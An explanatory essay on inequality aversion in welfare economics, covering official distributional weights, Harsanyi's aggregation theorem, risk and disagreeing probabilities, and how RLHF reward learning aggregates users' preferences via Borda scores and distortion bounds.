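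The weights can be useful even if the tax system isn't just. If a housing program costs high earners a dollar for every 40 cents that reach low earners, while taxes could deliver 59 cents, redistributing through taxes is better for both groups. But we can't use the weights to decide whether the government should redistribute more, because the calculation assumes that it already redistributes the right amount. Tax laws also reflect lobbying, compromise and mistakes about how people respond, and this method would count all of these as values.

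### Values in official guidance

Some governments write a number into their rules for appraising policies. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) gives UK officials this formula for weighting gains and losses to an income group:

weight = (national median income/group's median income)^1.3,

with incomes adjusted for the size and make-up of households. A pound counts about 2.5 times as much if the group has half the national median income, and 0.4 times as much if it has twice the median. Officials who use the weights must show the unweighted results beside them.

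The Treasury describes the 1.3 as an estimate of how quickly extra income loses its value, based on a review of international evidence. It is therefore a value of η, not γ, and the formula is utilitarian, converting pounds into utility before adding them. The estimate is uncertain. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which covers how to compare present and future benefits, lists estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 for the same quantity but uses 1.0. An exponent of 1.0 would lower the weight for a group on half the median income from 2.5 to 2.

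The US government adopted a similar formula, with an exponent of 1.4, in the November 2023 version of Circular A-4, its guide to analyzing regulations. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, but the Trump administration rescinded it early in 2025. In April 2025, Russell Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also revoked the 2023 version of the companion guide for federal programs, which contained the same weights, and restored the 1992 version.

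Supporters of these weights, including the Washington Center for Equitable Growth in *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), argue that the weights make a recorded dollar stand for the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* objects that the formula gives everyone the same utility function and heavily penalizes people with above-median incomes. If agencies weighted property losses this way, they might protect cheaper buildings over more expensive ones only because the owners of the cheaper buildings are poorer. The economist Kip Viscusi thinks even a centrist Democratic administration would probably have revoked the weights.

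Part of this objection is about how to redistribute. If taxes can help poor people at a lower cost than flood defenses can, it may be better to protect the more valuable property and transfer money separately. But poor people gain nothing from this unless someone makes the transfer.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, has considered and rejected inequality-aversion weights. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. Since May 2025 its manual has explained how companies can submit numerical evidence on health inequality, but NICE's *Support document* (2025) tells them not to apply the weights to QALYs. NICE considers the evidence for such weights insufficiently robust, according to a statement quoted in Healthcare Economist's *HTA Inequality*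 (2025). This is a reasonable view of any single number, given how much the survey results vary. But using an unweighted total also means choosing a value for inequality aversion, namely zero, which few respondents in any of the three national surveys chose.

### Carrying an estimate over to utilities

None of these figures can go directly into a function of utilities, because they are parameters for incomes, which combine η with γ. If η is 0.5, the formula η + γ(1−η) gives a γ below zero for the Finns' answers about the transfer and above 5 for their answers about wages. If we used the Treasury's 1.3 as γ after converting incomes into utilities, we would count the diminishing marginal utility of income twice.

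Parameters chosen for health are even harder to apply elsewhere. In England the richest fifth can expect only 19% more healthy years than the poorest fifth, so it takes a parameter of 10.95 to make gains to the poorest count seven times as much as gains to the richest. Applied to two people whose incomes differ by a factor of five, the same parameter would make an extra dollar for the poorer person count about 45 million times as much as one for the richer person.

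The weight given to the most deprived group also depends on how health is measured. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* compares several measures with the inequality aversion parameter fixed at 10. On one measure, the proportional gap between the most deprived and best-off groups is about 17%, so gains to the most deprived group count 4.79 times as much as gains to the best-off group. On another, the gap is about 36%, so they count 21.69 times as much.

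Carrying over the judgment behind a parameter is safer than carrying over the parameter itself. The median English respondent judged that a year of health for someone in the poorest fifth matters about seven times as much as a year for someone in the richest. If the richer person is twice as well off on our utility scale, and a year of health adds the same utility to both lives, the γ that reproduces this judgment is log 7/log 2, or about 2.8. If the year adds more utility to one life than to the other, we have to correct for that first. If respondents were thinking about desert or their own interests, the resulting γ will reflect those considerations too.

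### Whether public opinion should decide

A survey can measure what people think about inequality, but not whether they are right. Researchers who use surveys already accept this to some extent. An isoelastic rule can't represent the 27% of English and 41% of American respondents who were strict egalitarians, and a prioritarian must reject the views of the third of American respondents who favored the better-off. Anyone who overrules these people by appeal to the Pareto or Pigou–Dalton principle needs a reason to treat the median of the same survey as decisive.

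The argument for consulting the public is that somebody has to choose γ, and philosophers disagree about it as much as survey respondents do. Officials who spend public money according to their own moral views also impose those views on people who may reject them. This is a strong argument for leaving the choice to citizens or their representatives, but a weaker one for using the median answer from an online panel. Respondents have a few minutes to answer, no chance to hear objections and no responsibility for the result. A government that publishes its weights can face criticism and lose an election over them. Its weights will also change when the government does, as the history of Circular A-4 shows.

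Survey answers are better evidence when people have thought about them. Shimamoto and colleagues found that median inequality aversion among American respondents fell as they restricted the sample to people who had spent longer on the questionnaire. The median was 9.1 among those who took at least five minutes beyond the length of an explanatory video, 6.2 at ten minutes and 4.5 at fifteen. People who take longer may differ in other ways, but this pattern is a reason to distrust the highest figures.

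Removing careless answers makes a survey less democratic, though. The Dutch researchers excluded more than half of their respondents from the main analysis, and these were more often older, poorer and less educated. Reweighting the remaining answers restores each group's share of the sample, but it can't recover the opinions of people who found the task confusing. A small group with time to discuss real cases would probably give better answers than a large panel, but it would represent fewer people.

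Public opinion is therefore a good check on a proposed γ but a poor way to choose an exact value. If nearly everyone who understands a trade-off rejects what a value implies, the value's defenders should explain why those people are mistaken. But when thoughtful people disagree, the median of their answers doesn't show who is right.

### Reporting where the decision changes

We often don't need an exact value. The Green Book asks officials to calculate switching values, the values of an uncertain quantity at which an option stops being worth choosing. We can do the same for inequality aversion.

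The English survey paper includes an example from bowel cancer screening. With a fixed budget, a reminder for everyone would gain 4,000 QALYs per 100,000 people, while a reminder targeted at the most deprived would gain 3,850 and reduce inequality. The targeted reminder is better when the parameter exceeds 8, so the English median of 10.95 supports it, but the Dutch median of 5.36 would support the reminder for everyone. An analyst who reported only the result at 10.95 would hide how much the recommendation depends on one survey of 244 people.

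An inequality aversion parameter of 8 means little to most decision-makers, but we can express it as a relative weight. At current levels of health in England, it makes a small health gain to the poorest fifth count about four times as much as the same gain to the richest fifth. A health board can discuss whether four times is too much without knowing what an isoelastic function is.

For a decision based on utilities, the procedure has four steps:

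1. Rank the options at γ = 0, so that everyone can see the result without extra priority for the worse-off.
2. Raise γ and record each value at which the best option changes.
3. Express each of these switching values as the weight on a small gain to one person compared with the same gain to another.
4. Repeat the calculation with other plausible zeros of utility and, if the utilities come from incomes, other values of η.

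In option B of the running example, Ana has 4 and Chloe has 9. A small gain to Ana therefore counts 1.4 times as much as the same gain to Chloe at the lower switching value, γ = 0.39, and 18 times as much at the upper one, γ = 3.6. Anyone who thinks the right weight lies between 1.4 and 18 should choose B, and doesn't have to decide whether γ is 1 or 2.

Step 4 helps avoid false precision. If we lower everyone's zero by 10, so that Ana has 14 and Chloe 19 in option B, the switching values rise to about 1.3 and 10. The corresponding weights change much less, to 1.5 and 23. It is therefore better to show a decision-maker the weights than γ, whose meaning changes whenever the zero does.

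Sometimes the weights that people find reasonable lie on both sides of a switching value, as in the screening example. The analyst should then report both results and leave the choice to the responsible decision-maker, who can say publicly which trade-off they accepted and why.

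## Dealing with risk: expected utilities or final outcomes

So far, we have assumed that each option leads to a known list of utilities. Most policies have uncertain results, so a planner has to rank prospects, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that if planners handle risk consistently and respect unanimous preferences, they have to rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities, which seems to support utilitarianism.

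### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

A person satisfies expected-utility theory if we can give every outcome a number such that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected number. For now, we treat these numbers as the person's utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such numbers exist whenever the person's ranking of prospects meets a few conditions. One condition, independence, requires that the ranking of two prospects stay the same if we mix both with the same chance of a third.

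The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies expected-utility theory.
- Society's ranking does too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is society.

It follows that society's utility is

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where the a's are fixed weights and b is a constant. If we also require the strong Pareto principle for prospects, we can choose weights that are all positive. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, quote Harsanyi's view that these assumptions are "almost trivial".

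*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little mathematics. Here is a condensed version for Ana and Ben. Each person's worst outcome has utility 0 and their best has utility 1. W(u, v) is society's utility when Ana has u and Ben has v, with W(0, 0) = 0.

1. Compare an even chance of (u, v) or (0, 0) with an even chance of (u, 0) or (0, v). Ana's expected utility is u/2 in both and Ben's is v/2 in both, so society must be indifferent. This means that W(u, v) = W(u, 0) + W(0, v).
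2. Compare (u, 0) for sure with a prospect that gives (1, 0) with probability u and (0, 0) otherwise. Ana and Ben are again indifferent, so W(u, 0) = u × W(1, 0). In the same way, W(0, v) = v × W(0, 1).
3. Putting these together, W(u, v) = W(1, 0) × u + W(0, 1) × v, which is a weighted sum.

An egalitarian should object to the first step. When u and v are both 1, it implies that an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0) and an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) are equally good. But Ana and Ben always end up equal under the first prospect and never under the second.

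### What the theorem leaves open

The weights W(1, 0) and W(0, 1) depend on how society compares giving Ana her best outcome and Ben his worst with the reverse. The premises don't determine this comparison. Suppose the utilities in the running example, A = (1, 9, 11), B = (4, 6, 9) and C = (5, 5, 6), come from choices between prospects. If Ben and Chloe each have a weight of 1, the best option is A when Ana's weight is below 5/3, B when it is between 5/3 and 4, and C when it is above 4. All of these weights are consistent with the theorem.

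Requiring equal weights doesn't help until we have a common unit. If we multiply Ana's utilities by 10 and divide her weight by 10, the ranking stays the same, so we can always make the weights equal by changing the units. Harsanyi later proposed choosing the units this way, but Mongin and Pivato object that the theorem doesn't justify it. A common unit has to come from some other way of comparing people, such as normalization.

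If we can compare levels of well-being, impartiality narrows the choice of utility functions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk assume that swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. For any two levels w and v, Ana's utility at w plus Ben's at v must then equal Ana's at v plus Ben's at w. So the difference between their utilities must be the same at every level of well-being, and a constant difference doesn't affect a ranking by sums. We can then use one utility function for everyone, but only if everyone has the same attitude to risks to their well-being. If Ana is cautious and Ben is bold, the theorem's premises conflict with impartiality.

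### Whether the sum is a sum of well-being

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each think a well-being of 25 for sure is as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. Utilities of 0, 5 and 10 for well-being levels of 0, 25 and 100 represent this attitude, because 5 is halfway between 0 and 10. These utilities are the square roots of the well-being levels. If the same pattern holds at other levels, Harsanyi's sum is a sum of square roots of well-being, like a prioritarian's sum under an isoelastic rule with γ = 0.5.

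Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, denied that the theorem supports utilitarianism. The utilities in it represent choices between prospects, and Sen complained that the theorem has "no independent concept of individual utilities" for society to add up. Weymark added that the choice of these numbers is arbitrary. Their square roots or cubes represent the same preferences, although we can't rank prospects by the expected value of those transformed numbers.

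Harsanyi replied that if we use these utilities to represent people's interests whenever we choose a policy, refusing to call them welfare only disguises the fact that we are utilitarians. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, admits that this reply misses Sen's point but thinks Harsanyi was right anyway. On this view, words like "well-being" are too vague to determine whether a rise from 25 to 100 is larger than a rise from 0 to 25. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this to calling one box "twice the size" of another, which could mean twice the height or twice the volume. If so, we can legitimately use choices between prospects to make "well-being" precise, and the sum of the resulting numbers would be a sum of well-being.

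That defense works only if we have no other good way to compare gains. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several candidates, such as asking directly which of two changes would be better for someone. If people answer such questions consistently, and their answers conflict with their choices between prospects, Sen's objection stands.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen differently. They start with a utilitarian who measures well-being without using prospects and ranks outcomes that are certain by total well-being. They then assume that this ranking can be extended to prospects while meeting Harsanyi's premises. The ranking of certain outcomes is then both a sum of well-being and a weighted sum of the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem. If people's interests are varied enough, this is possible only if each person's utility is a straight-line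 function of their well-being. Anyone else who accepts the premises must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being.

However, a prioritarian could use the same proof. If we start by ranking outcomes by the total of the square roots of people's well-being, and then extend that ranking to prospects, the square roots are the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem. The two starting points can't both be correct for the same people.

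Caradonna and Raines's theory of common units makes Harsanyi's choice of utilities less arbitrary than Weymark claimed, because it leaves few alternatives when preferences are varied enough. But one of those alternatives leads to Nash welfare.

To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi needs a further premise, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis: one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives them more expected well-being. An even chance of 0 or 100 units of well-being would then be as good for Ana as 50 for sure, which Broome points out looks implausible. But even without the hypothesis, the theorem ties the priority we give to the worse off to the caution about risk that is appropriate within one life. A prioritarian who wants to give the worse off more priority than this must reject one of the theorem's premises.

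### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal claims to a good we can't divide, and whoever gets it has a utility of 1 while the other has 0. We can give it to Ana or toss a coin for it. The expected total utility is 1 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Diamond thought we should toss the coin because it gives Ben "a fair shake".

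Independence rules out this preference, because it implies that if (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, so is any lottery between them. Mongin and Pivato point out that rejecting independence isn't enough to escape the problem. A much weaker principle, dominance, forbids preferring one prospect to another if both lead to equally good outcomes whatever happens. Inequality is the same whoever wins, so someone who cares only about inequality in final outcomes is also indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing the winner directly.

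Harsanyi answered that the "great lottery of life" had already given Ben a chance, since he could have been born as Ana. But it is hard to see why this should satisfy Ben when we could give him a real chance now. Another objection is that if we follow Diamond's reasoning, we can never hand over the good. Once the coin has landed in Ana's favor, giving her the good leaves Ben with no chance, so we should apparently toss again. The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal reply that we should count the chances people had before the first toss, so we don't need a second.

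Broome's solution is to include fairness in the description of the outcome. Losing a fair toss is better for Ben than having no chance at all, so his utility might be 0.1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The total is then 1.1 with the toss and 1 without it. This explains why the toss is better and keeps expected-utility theory, but it makes Harsanyi's proof harder to apply. The proof assumes that we can combine outcomes freely, but we can't give Ben the outcome of losing a fair toss in a prospect that doesn't include one.

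### Judging prospects or judging outcomes

From here on, utilities measure well-being, and each person's interest in a prospect is its expected utility. Suppose Ana and Ben face a gamble with an even chance of giving them utilities of (9, 1) or (1, 9). Each has an expected utility of 5, so both prefer the gamble to (4.5, 4.5) for sure. But a planner who adds up the square roots of final utilities scores the gamble at 4.00 and the sure option at 4.24, and so chooses the sure option against both their preferences.

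The planner rejects the gamble because it will turn out worse however it ends. Anyone who thinks that (9, 1) and (1, 9) are both worse than (4.5, 4.5) must either reject a prospect that everyone prefers or accept one that is certain to have a worse result. Economists call the first approach ex post, because it judges outcomes after the risk resolves, and the second ex ante, because it judges prospects before the risk resolves.

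A second gamble, with an even chance of (9, 9) or (1, 1), helps distinguish the main rules. Ana and Ben face the same individual risks as before but always end up equal.

| Rule | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | (9, 9) or (1, 1) | (4.5, 4.5) for sure | Diamond's coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected utility | 10 | 10 | 9 | Indifferent |
| Square roots of expected utilities | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.24 | Favors it |
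| Expected total of square roots | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.24 | Indifferent |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 | Indifferent |

Utilitarians avoid the conflict because they think (9, 1), with a total of 10, is better than (4.5, 4.5). By Harsanyi's theorem, only their kind of rule respects both unanimous preferences and expected-utility theory for society. However, utilitarians can't object to the inequality in (9, 1).

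The second rule applies inequality aversion to expected utilities. It respects unanimous preferences and explains the appeal of Diamond's coin toss, but it can choose an option that is certain to turn out badly. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) gives the example of a climate change that will either help the extreme latitudes and harm the low ones or do the reverse. If everyone's chances of gaining and losing balance out, this rule treats the change as harmless, even if both results are far worse than the present distribution.

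Fleurbaey imagines an adviser who shares the planner's values and knows what will happen. In our first gamble, the adviser would recommend the sure option whether the result would be (9, 1) or (1, 9). The planner can work this out without knowing the result, and should therefore choose the sure option too. This is a persuasive argument for judging final outcomes, provided their descriptions cover everything that matters, including whether people had a fair chance.

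Adler defends the third rule, expected prioritarianism, which takes the expected value of a prioritarian score. He and the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico, quoted by Mongin and Pivato, argue that policymakers should focus on "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". The difference matters for disasters that threaten everyone but strike only a few. Suppose 1,000 people each have a utility of 100, and one of them is certain to fall to 1, but nobody knows who. Each person would give up at most 0.099, their expected loss, to remove the risk. If we add the square roots of final utilities, removing the risk is worth taking up to 0.18 from each person.

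However, this rule also rejects the second gamble, in which no inequality can arise. It gives both gambles a score of 4 because it considers each person's possible outcomes separately. A prioritarian can reply that low well-being is bad whatever others have. But if the gamble is better for both Ana and Ben, and will leave them equally well off, it is hard to say for whose sake we should refuse it.

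### Fleurbaey's compromise

Fleurbaey proposes ranking prospects by their expected equally distributed equivalent, which is the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. Using the square roots of utilities, (9, 1) is as good as 4 for everyone, because the average of 3 and 1 is 2, and 2 squared is 4. So is (1, 9), so the first gamble is worth 4 and the planner rejects it. The second gamble gives everyone 9 or everyone 1, so it is worth 5 and the planner accepts it.

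The rule follows from three requirements. The first, dominance, lets us replace each possible outcome with its equally distributed equivalent. Everyone then faces the same risk, and the second requirement is to respect unanimous preferences in that case. The third is to respect unanimous preferences when there is no risk, which guarantees that every outcome has an equally distributed equivalent.

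This rule still rejects a gamble that Ana and Ben both want when it leads to inequality. It also fails separability. Suppose Ana can choose between an even chance of a utility of 9 or 1 and a sure utility of 4.5, and the only other person we count is Dana, who died long ago. If Dana's utility was 1, the gamble scores higher, at 2.50 against 2.44. If it was 9, the sure option scores higher, at 6.56 against 6.50. Whether we let Ana take a risk that affects nobody else therefore depends on Dana's utility.

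*Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that a rule of this kind can ignore the utilities of the dead only if it is utilitarian or takes a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form can accommodate any degree of inequality aversion, but only if people's utilities stay within certain limits.

Other economists average an ex ante score and an ex post score, but Fleurbaey objects that this has the drawbacks of both. A planner who is averse to inequality must therefore decide which drawback to accept. If most of the risks are shared, as with a threat to a whole country, Fleurbaey's rule has a clear advantage. If the affected people are a small part of a large population, being able to ignore everyone else may matter more, which favors expected prioritarianism.

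### When people disagree about the probabilities

So far, everyone has used the same probabilities. Suppose instead that Ana thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and Ben thinks there is a 40% chance. In a bet adapted from an example by Mongin and Pivato, Ana gains 10 if it rains and loses 12 if it doesn't, while Ben loses 12 if it rains and gains 10 if it doesn't. Each expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, so both want to bet, but their total utility will fall by 2 whether or not it rains.

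Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity, because Ana and Ben want the same thing for incompatible reasons. Spurious unanimity is a problem even for utilitarians, who could respect unanimous preferences when everyone used the same probabilities. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects, society's preferences can't satisfy both expected-utility theory and the strong Pareto principle for prospects.

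Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that unanimity should count only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. The planner can then ignore the agreement to bet on rain. With this change, society's utility for outcomes is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities.

Even this restricted principle can fail when people have different information. In another example from Mongin and Pivato, Ana and Ben start by giving three scenarios probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. Ana then learns that the third scenario is false, and Ben learns that the first is false. Ana now gives the first scenario a probability of about 96%, Ben gives the third about 96%, and both give the second about 4%. One policy gives each of them 100 unless the second scenario is true, and another gives each of them 100 only if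 it is true. They agree that the first policy has about a 96% chance of success, so the restricted principle favors it. But their combined information rules out the first and third scenarios, so the second is true and the first policy gives them nothing. A planner should therefore ask people what they know before relying on their agreement.

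## Learning users' utilities from their comparisons of AI outputs

A company that trains a language model has to choose one way for it to behave for millions of people who want different things. It usually asks some of them to pick the better of two answers, many times over, and learns from their choices. In this section, utility means how strongly a person prefers an answer. The standard training method models all the choices as coming from one person who sometimes makes mistakes. When people disagree, the method also determines how much each person's preferences count, even if nobody intended it to.

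### From choices to scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score, to predict these choices.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

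The second step relies on the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If answers y and z have scores r(y) and r(z), the model gives the probability that a person picks y as

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If everyone had the same utilities and made mistakes at the rate this formula predicts, the scores would approach those utilities, except that their zero point would be arbitrary.

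### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose instead that people disagree, but we have unlimited comparisons for one prompt and can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the learned reward then ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against answers drawn at random from the pool that people compare.

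If we raise r(y) slightly, the fit improves as long as y wins more often than the scores predict, and gets worse if y wins less often. At the best fit, the actual and predicted shares must therefore be equal:

Borda score of y = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over answers z in the pool.

Because the right-hand side rises with r(y) and the formula is the same for every answer, an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found this equation in 1929.

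If Ana, Ben and Chloe choose between options A, B and C without mistakes, A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B and two thirds with C, and B wins two thirds of its comparisons with C. The scores are then about 0.47 for A, 0 for B and −0.47 for C. These scores would be the same if Ana's utility under A were −1,000 instead of 1, because her ranking would not change.

The Borda count also violates Arrow's independence condition, so adding a paraphrase of an answer can raise that answer's rank. Suppose 60% of people prefer x to y, and we add a slightly worse paraphrase of y, which everyone ranks just below the original. x still wins 60% of its comparisons, but y now averages 70%, because it wins 40% of its comparisons with x and all of those with the paraphrase. The reward model therefore ranks y first. Language models produce paraphrases easily, so this can happen without anyone intending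 it. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone has to decide which answers are close enough to count as copies.

Real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer, so they can't set each score independently. As a result, a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of their features can rank z above y even if everyone prefers y to z, because getting that pair wrong lets it fit other comparisons better. The proof that this can happen uses constructed cases, so it doesn't show how often it happens in practice.

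### Strong preferences that the data hide

Suppose a third of users prefer y to z by 10, and two thirds prefer z to y by 1.1. If they choose according to the logistic formula σ, the first group picks y almost every time and the second picks it 25% of the time. Overall, y wins

1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 25% = 50%.

But the average utility of y is higher by 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 1.1 = 2.6. If all users were indifferent, the choices would also split evenly, but the two options would have the same average utility. With only one choice from each user, no amount of data can distinguish these two populations.

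The problem is that the logistic curve flattens out. A preference of 1.1 moves a person's choice 25 percentage points away from an even chance, and a preference of 10 moves it 50 points, so a preference nine times as strong has only twice the effect. We could recover average utilities if the probability of choosing an answer rose linearly with the difference in utility.

The resulting error has no upper limit. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of users prefer one answer by 1 unit of utility and the rest prefer the other by some large amount M. The first answer wins at least 51% of comparisons however large M is, so the reward model always ranks it first.

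Aouad and colleagues also analyze learning from many different comparisons. They describe each answer by a list of features and each user by a preference vector of how much they care about each feature. A user's utility from an answer is the sum of its features, weighted by that vector. If the differences between paired answers follow a normal distribution, the reward model learns a weighted average of the users' vectors. Each user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is their probability of picking the first answer. This is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and close to zero for someone whose choices are almost fully predictable.

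Standard reward learning implicitly normalizes users' utilities, pulling strong and weak preferences towards the same size. Under the paper's assumptions, a user's weight falls about as fast as the strength of their preferences rises, so their total influence approaches a ceiling rather than falling to zero. If one user's utility differences are typically about 1 and another's are about 10, the second user has roughly twice the influence of the first. The paper's conclusion that the method ignores the users who care most is therefore too strong.

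### How much average utility we can lose

A method that can't find the best answer might still find one that is nearly as good. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of what the method chooses. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method achieves half the average utility that was possible.

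They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that a user picks y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))). The number β, which is the same for everyone, measures how consistently people choose. At β = 5, someone who gives one answer a utility of 1 and the other 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. They consider one prompt at a time and unlimited comparisons. The bounds depend on

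D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

| Method | Distortion | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least D | At least 2.5 | At least 5 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | D | 2.5 | 5 |
| Standard reward learning, model free to change | At most D², and at least about β when β is large | At most 6.4 | At most 25 |
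| Standard reward learning, model kept near its earlier behavior | Can grow exponentially with β | No general limit given | No general limit given |

An example at β = 5 shows why no method does better than D. About 9% of users assign utility 1 to answer a and 0 to every other answer. The rest assign 0 to a and 0.04 to every other answer. Every comparison then splits 50:50, so the data can't distinguish a from the others. But the average utility of a is 0.092, while that of each other answer is 0.036, a ratio of 2.5. If there are many answers, a method that can only guess will almost always miss a.

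Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit without using a reward model. (The name refers to Nash's theory of games, not to Nash welfare.) It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats more than half the time. In particular, it wins at least half of its comparisons with the mixture that has the highest average utility. If U is the average utility of the chosen mixture and U* that of the best one, its share of wins is at most

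1/2 + β(U/4 − ℓU*), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

Here 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. Since the share is at least 1/2, U/4 must be at least ℓU*, so U*/U is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D.

Standard reward learning can do much worse when the model has to stay near its earlier behavior. Suppose β is 10 and there are three answers, a, b and c. Nearly all users give c a utility of 1, a 0.1 and b 0, but 0.02% give b a utility of 1 and the others 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because of its few supporters. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, b therefore gets a higher score than a. This does no harm if the model can produce c. But if staying near its earlier behavior makes c almost impossible, training leads the model to produce b rather than a. The average utility is then 0.0002 instead of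 0.1, so the distortion is 500.

These proofs concern worst cases and don't estimate how badly today's models serve their users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a better idea of ordinary losses. Their method uses one comparison per user but can give different answers to different groups, such as older people or experts. They prove that, with enough data, its distortion is at most D for every group the developer names in advance, even if the groups overlap. If the members of a group share a favorite answer that the model may give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

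To test the method, they treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one error-free choice for each person. The average distortion for the worst-served of six groups was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning did worse for the worst-served group than no learning at all, although it raised the whole population's average utility. All of these losses are small, considering that D is infinite when people never make mistakes. However, the experiment kept every method fairly close to serving the coffees equally often, which limited how badly any of them could do. The researchers also chose the groups after looking at part of the data.

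### Two comparisons reveal inequality

A designer who wants an inequality-averse welfare function needs to know how utilities vary between users, as well as their average. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that one comparison per user can reveal the average but not the variation. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of features, as in the sign-estimator study, that each user's vector of weights has length 1, and that we can produce pairs of answers that differ in any combination of features.

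Suppose we ask a user to compare pairs of answers that differ in random directions, and record which direction the user prefers each time. The average of these directions points along the user's preference vector and has the same length for every user. If we instead ask each of many users one random question, the same calculation gives the average preference vector, from which we can work out the average utility of every answer.

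Suppose answers differ in length and formality. In one population, half the users want longer answers, half want shorter ones and nobody cares about formality. In another, half want formal answers, half want informal ones and nobody cares about length. Every comparison splits 50:50 in both populations, so the split doesn't show which attribute users disagree about. But a very long answer would please half of the first population and annoy the other half, while nobody in the second would care about its length.

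Asking each user two questions distinguishes the populations. The first answer is longer than the second in both questions, but it is more formal in one and less formal in the other. Users in the first population pick the first answer both times or neither time, while users in the second pick it exactly once. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per user are always enough, in principle, to identify the whole distribution of preferences. One comparison per user is also enough if it asks whether the user strongly prefers an answer, for almost any definition of "strongly".

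The number of users we need to estimate the average and variance of preferences grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, so we can realistically apply a rule that subtracts some multiple of the standard deviation from average utility. To detect whether preferences are skewed, the guarantee for two comparisons per user requires a number of users that grows with the eleventh power of the number of features. With 1,000 features, that is far more people than have ever lived, although a better method might need fewer.

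We can estimate Nash welfare without knowing the whole distribution of utilities if they are positive and we know their range. For example, if nobody's utility is more than four times anyone else's, the average and variance determine the average logarithm of utility to within 0.04.

One comparison per user is enough to maximize average utility here, unlike in the example with preferences of 10 and 1.1, because Ge and colleagues give every preference vector the same length. If answers differ in only one feature, every user's preference is then either +1 or −1, and maximizing average utility is the same as majority voting. In the earlier example, z would win by two thirds to one third. Ge and colleagues assume that the minority's preference is as strong as everyone else's instead of estimating its strength from the comparisons.

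### Signals of how strongly people feel

Developers can also collect direct evidence of how strong preferences are. The simplest way is to ask, and some datasets already record whether an annotator's preference is strong or weak. Halpern and colleagues report that asking people to pick the best of three answers can reveal nearly everything about the distribution of utilities, under suitable assumptions about its structure.

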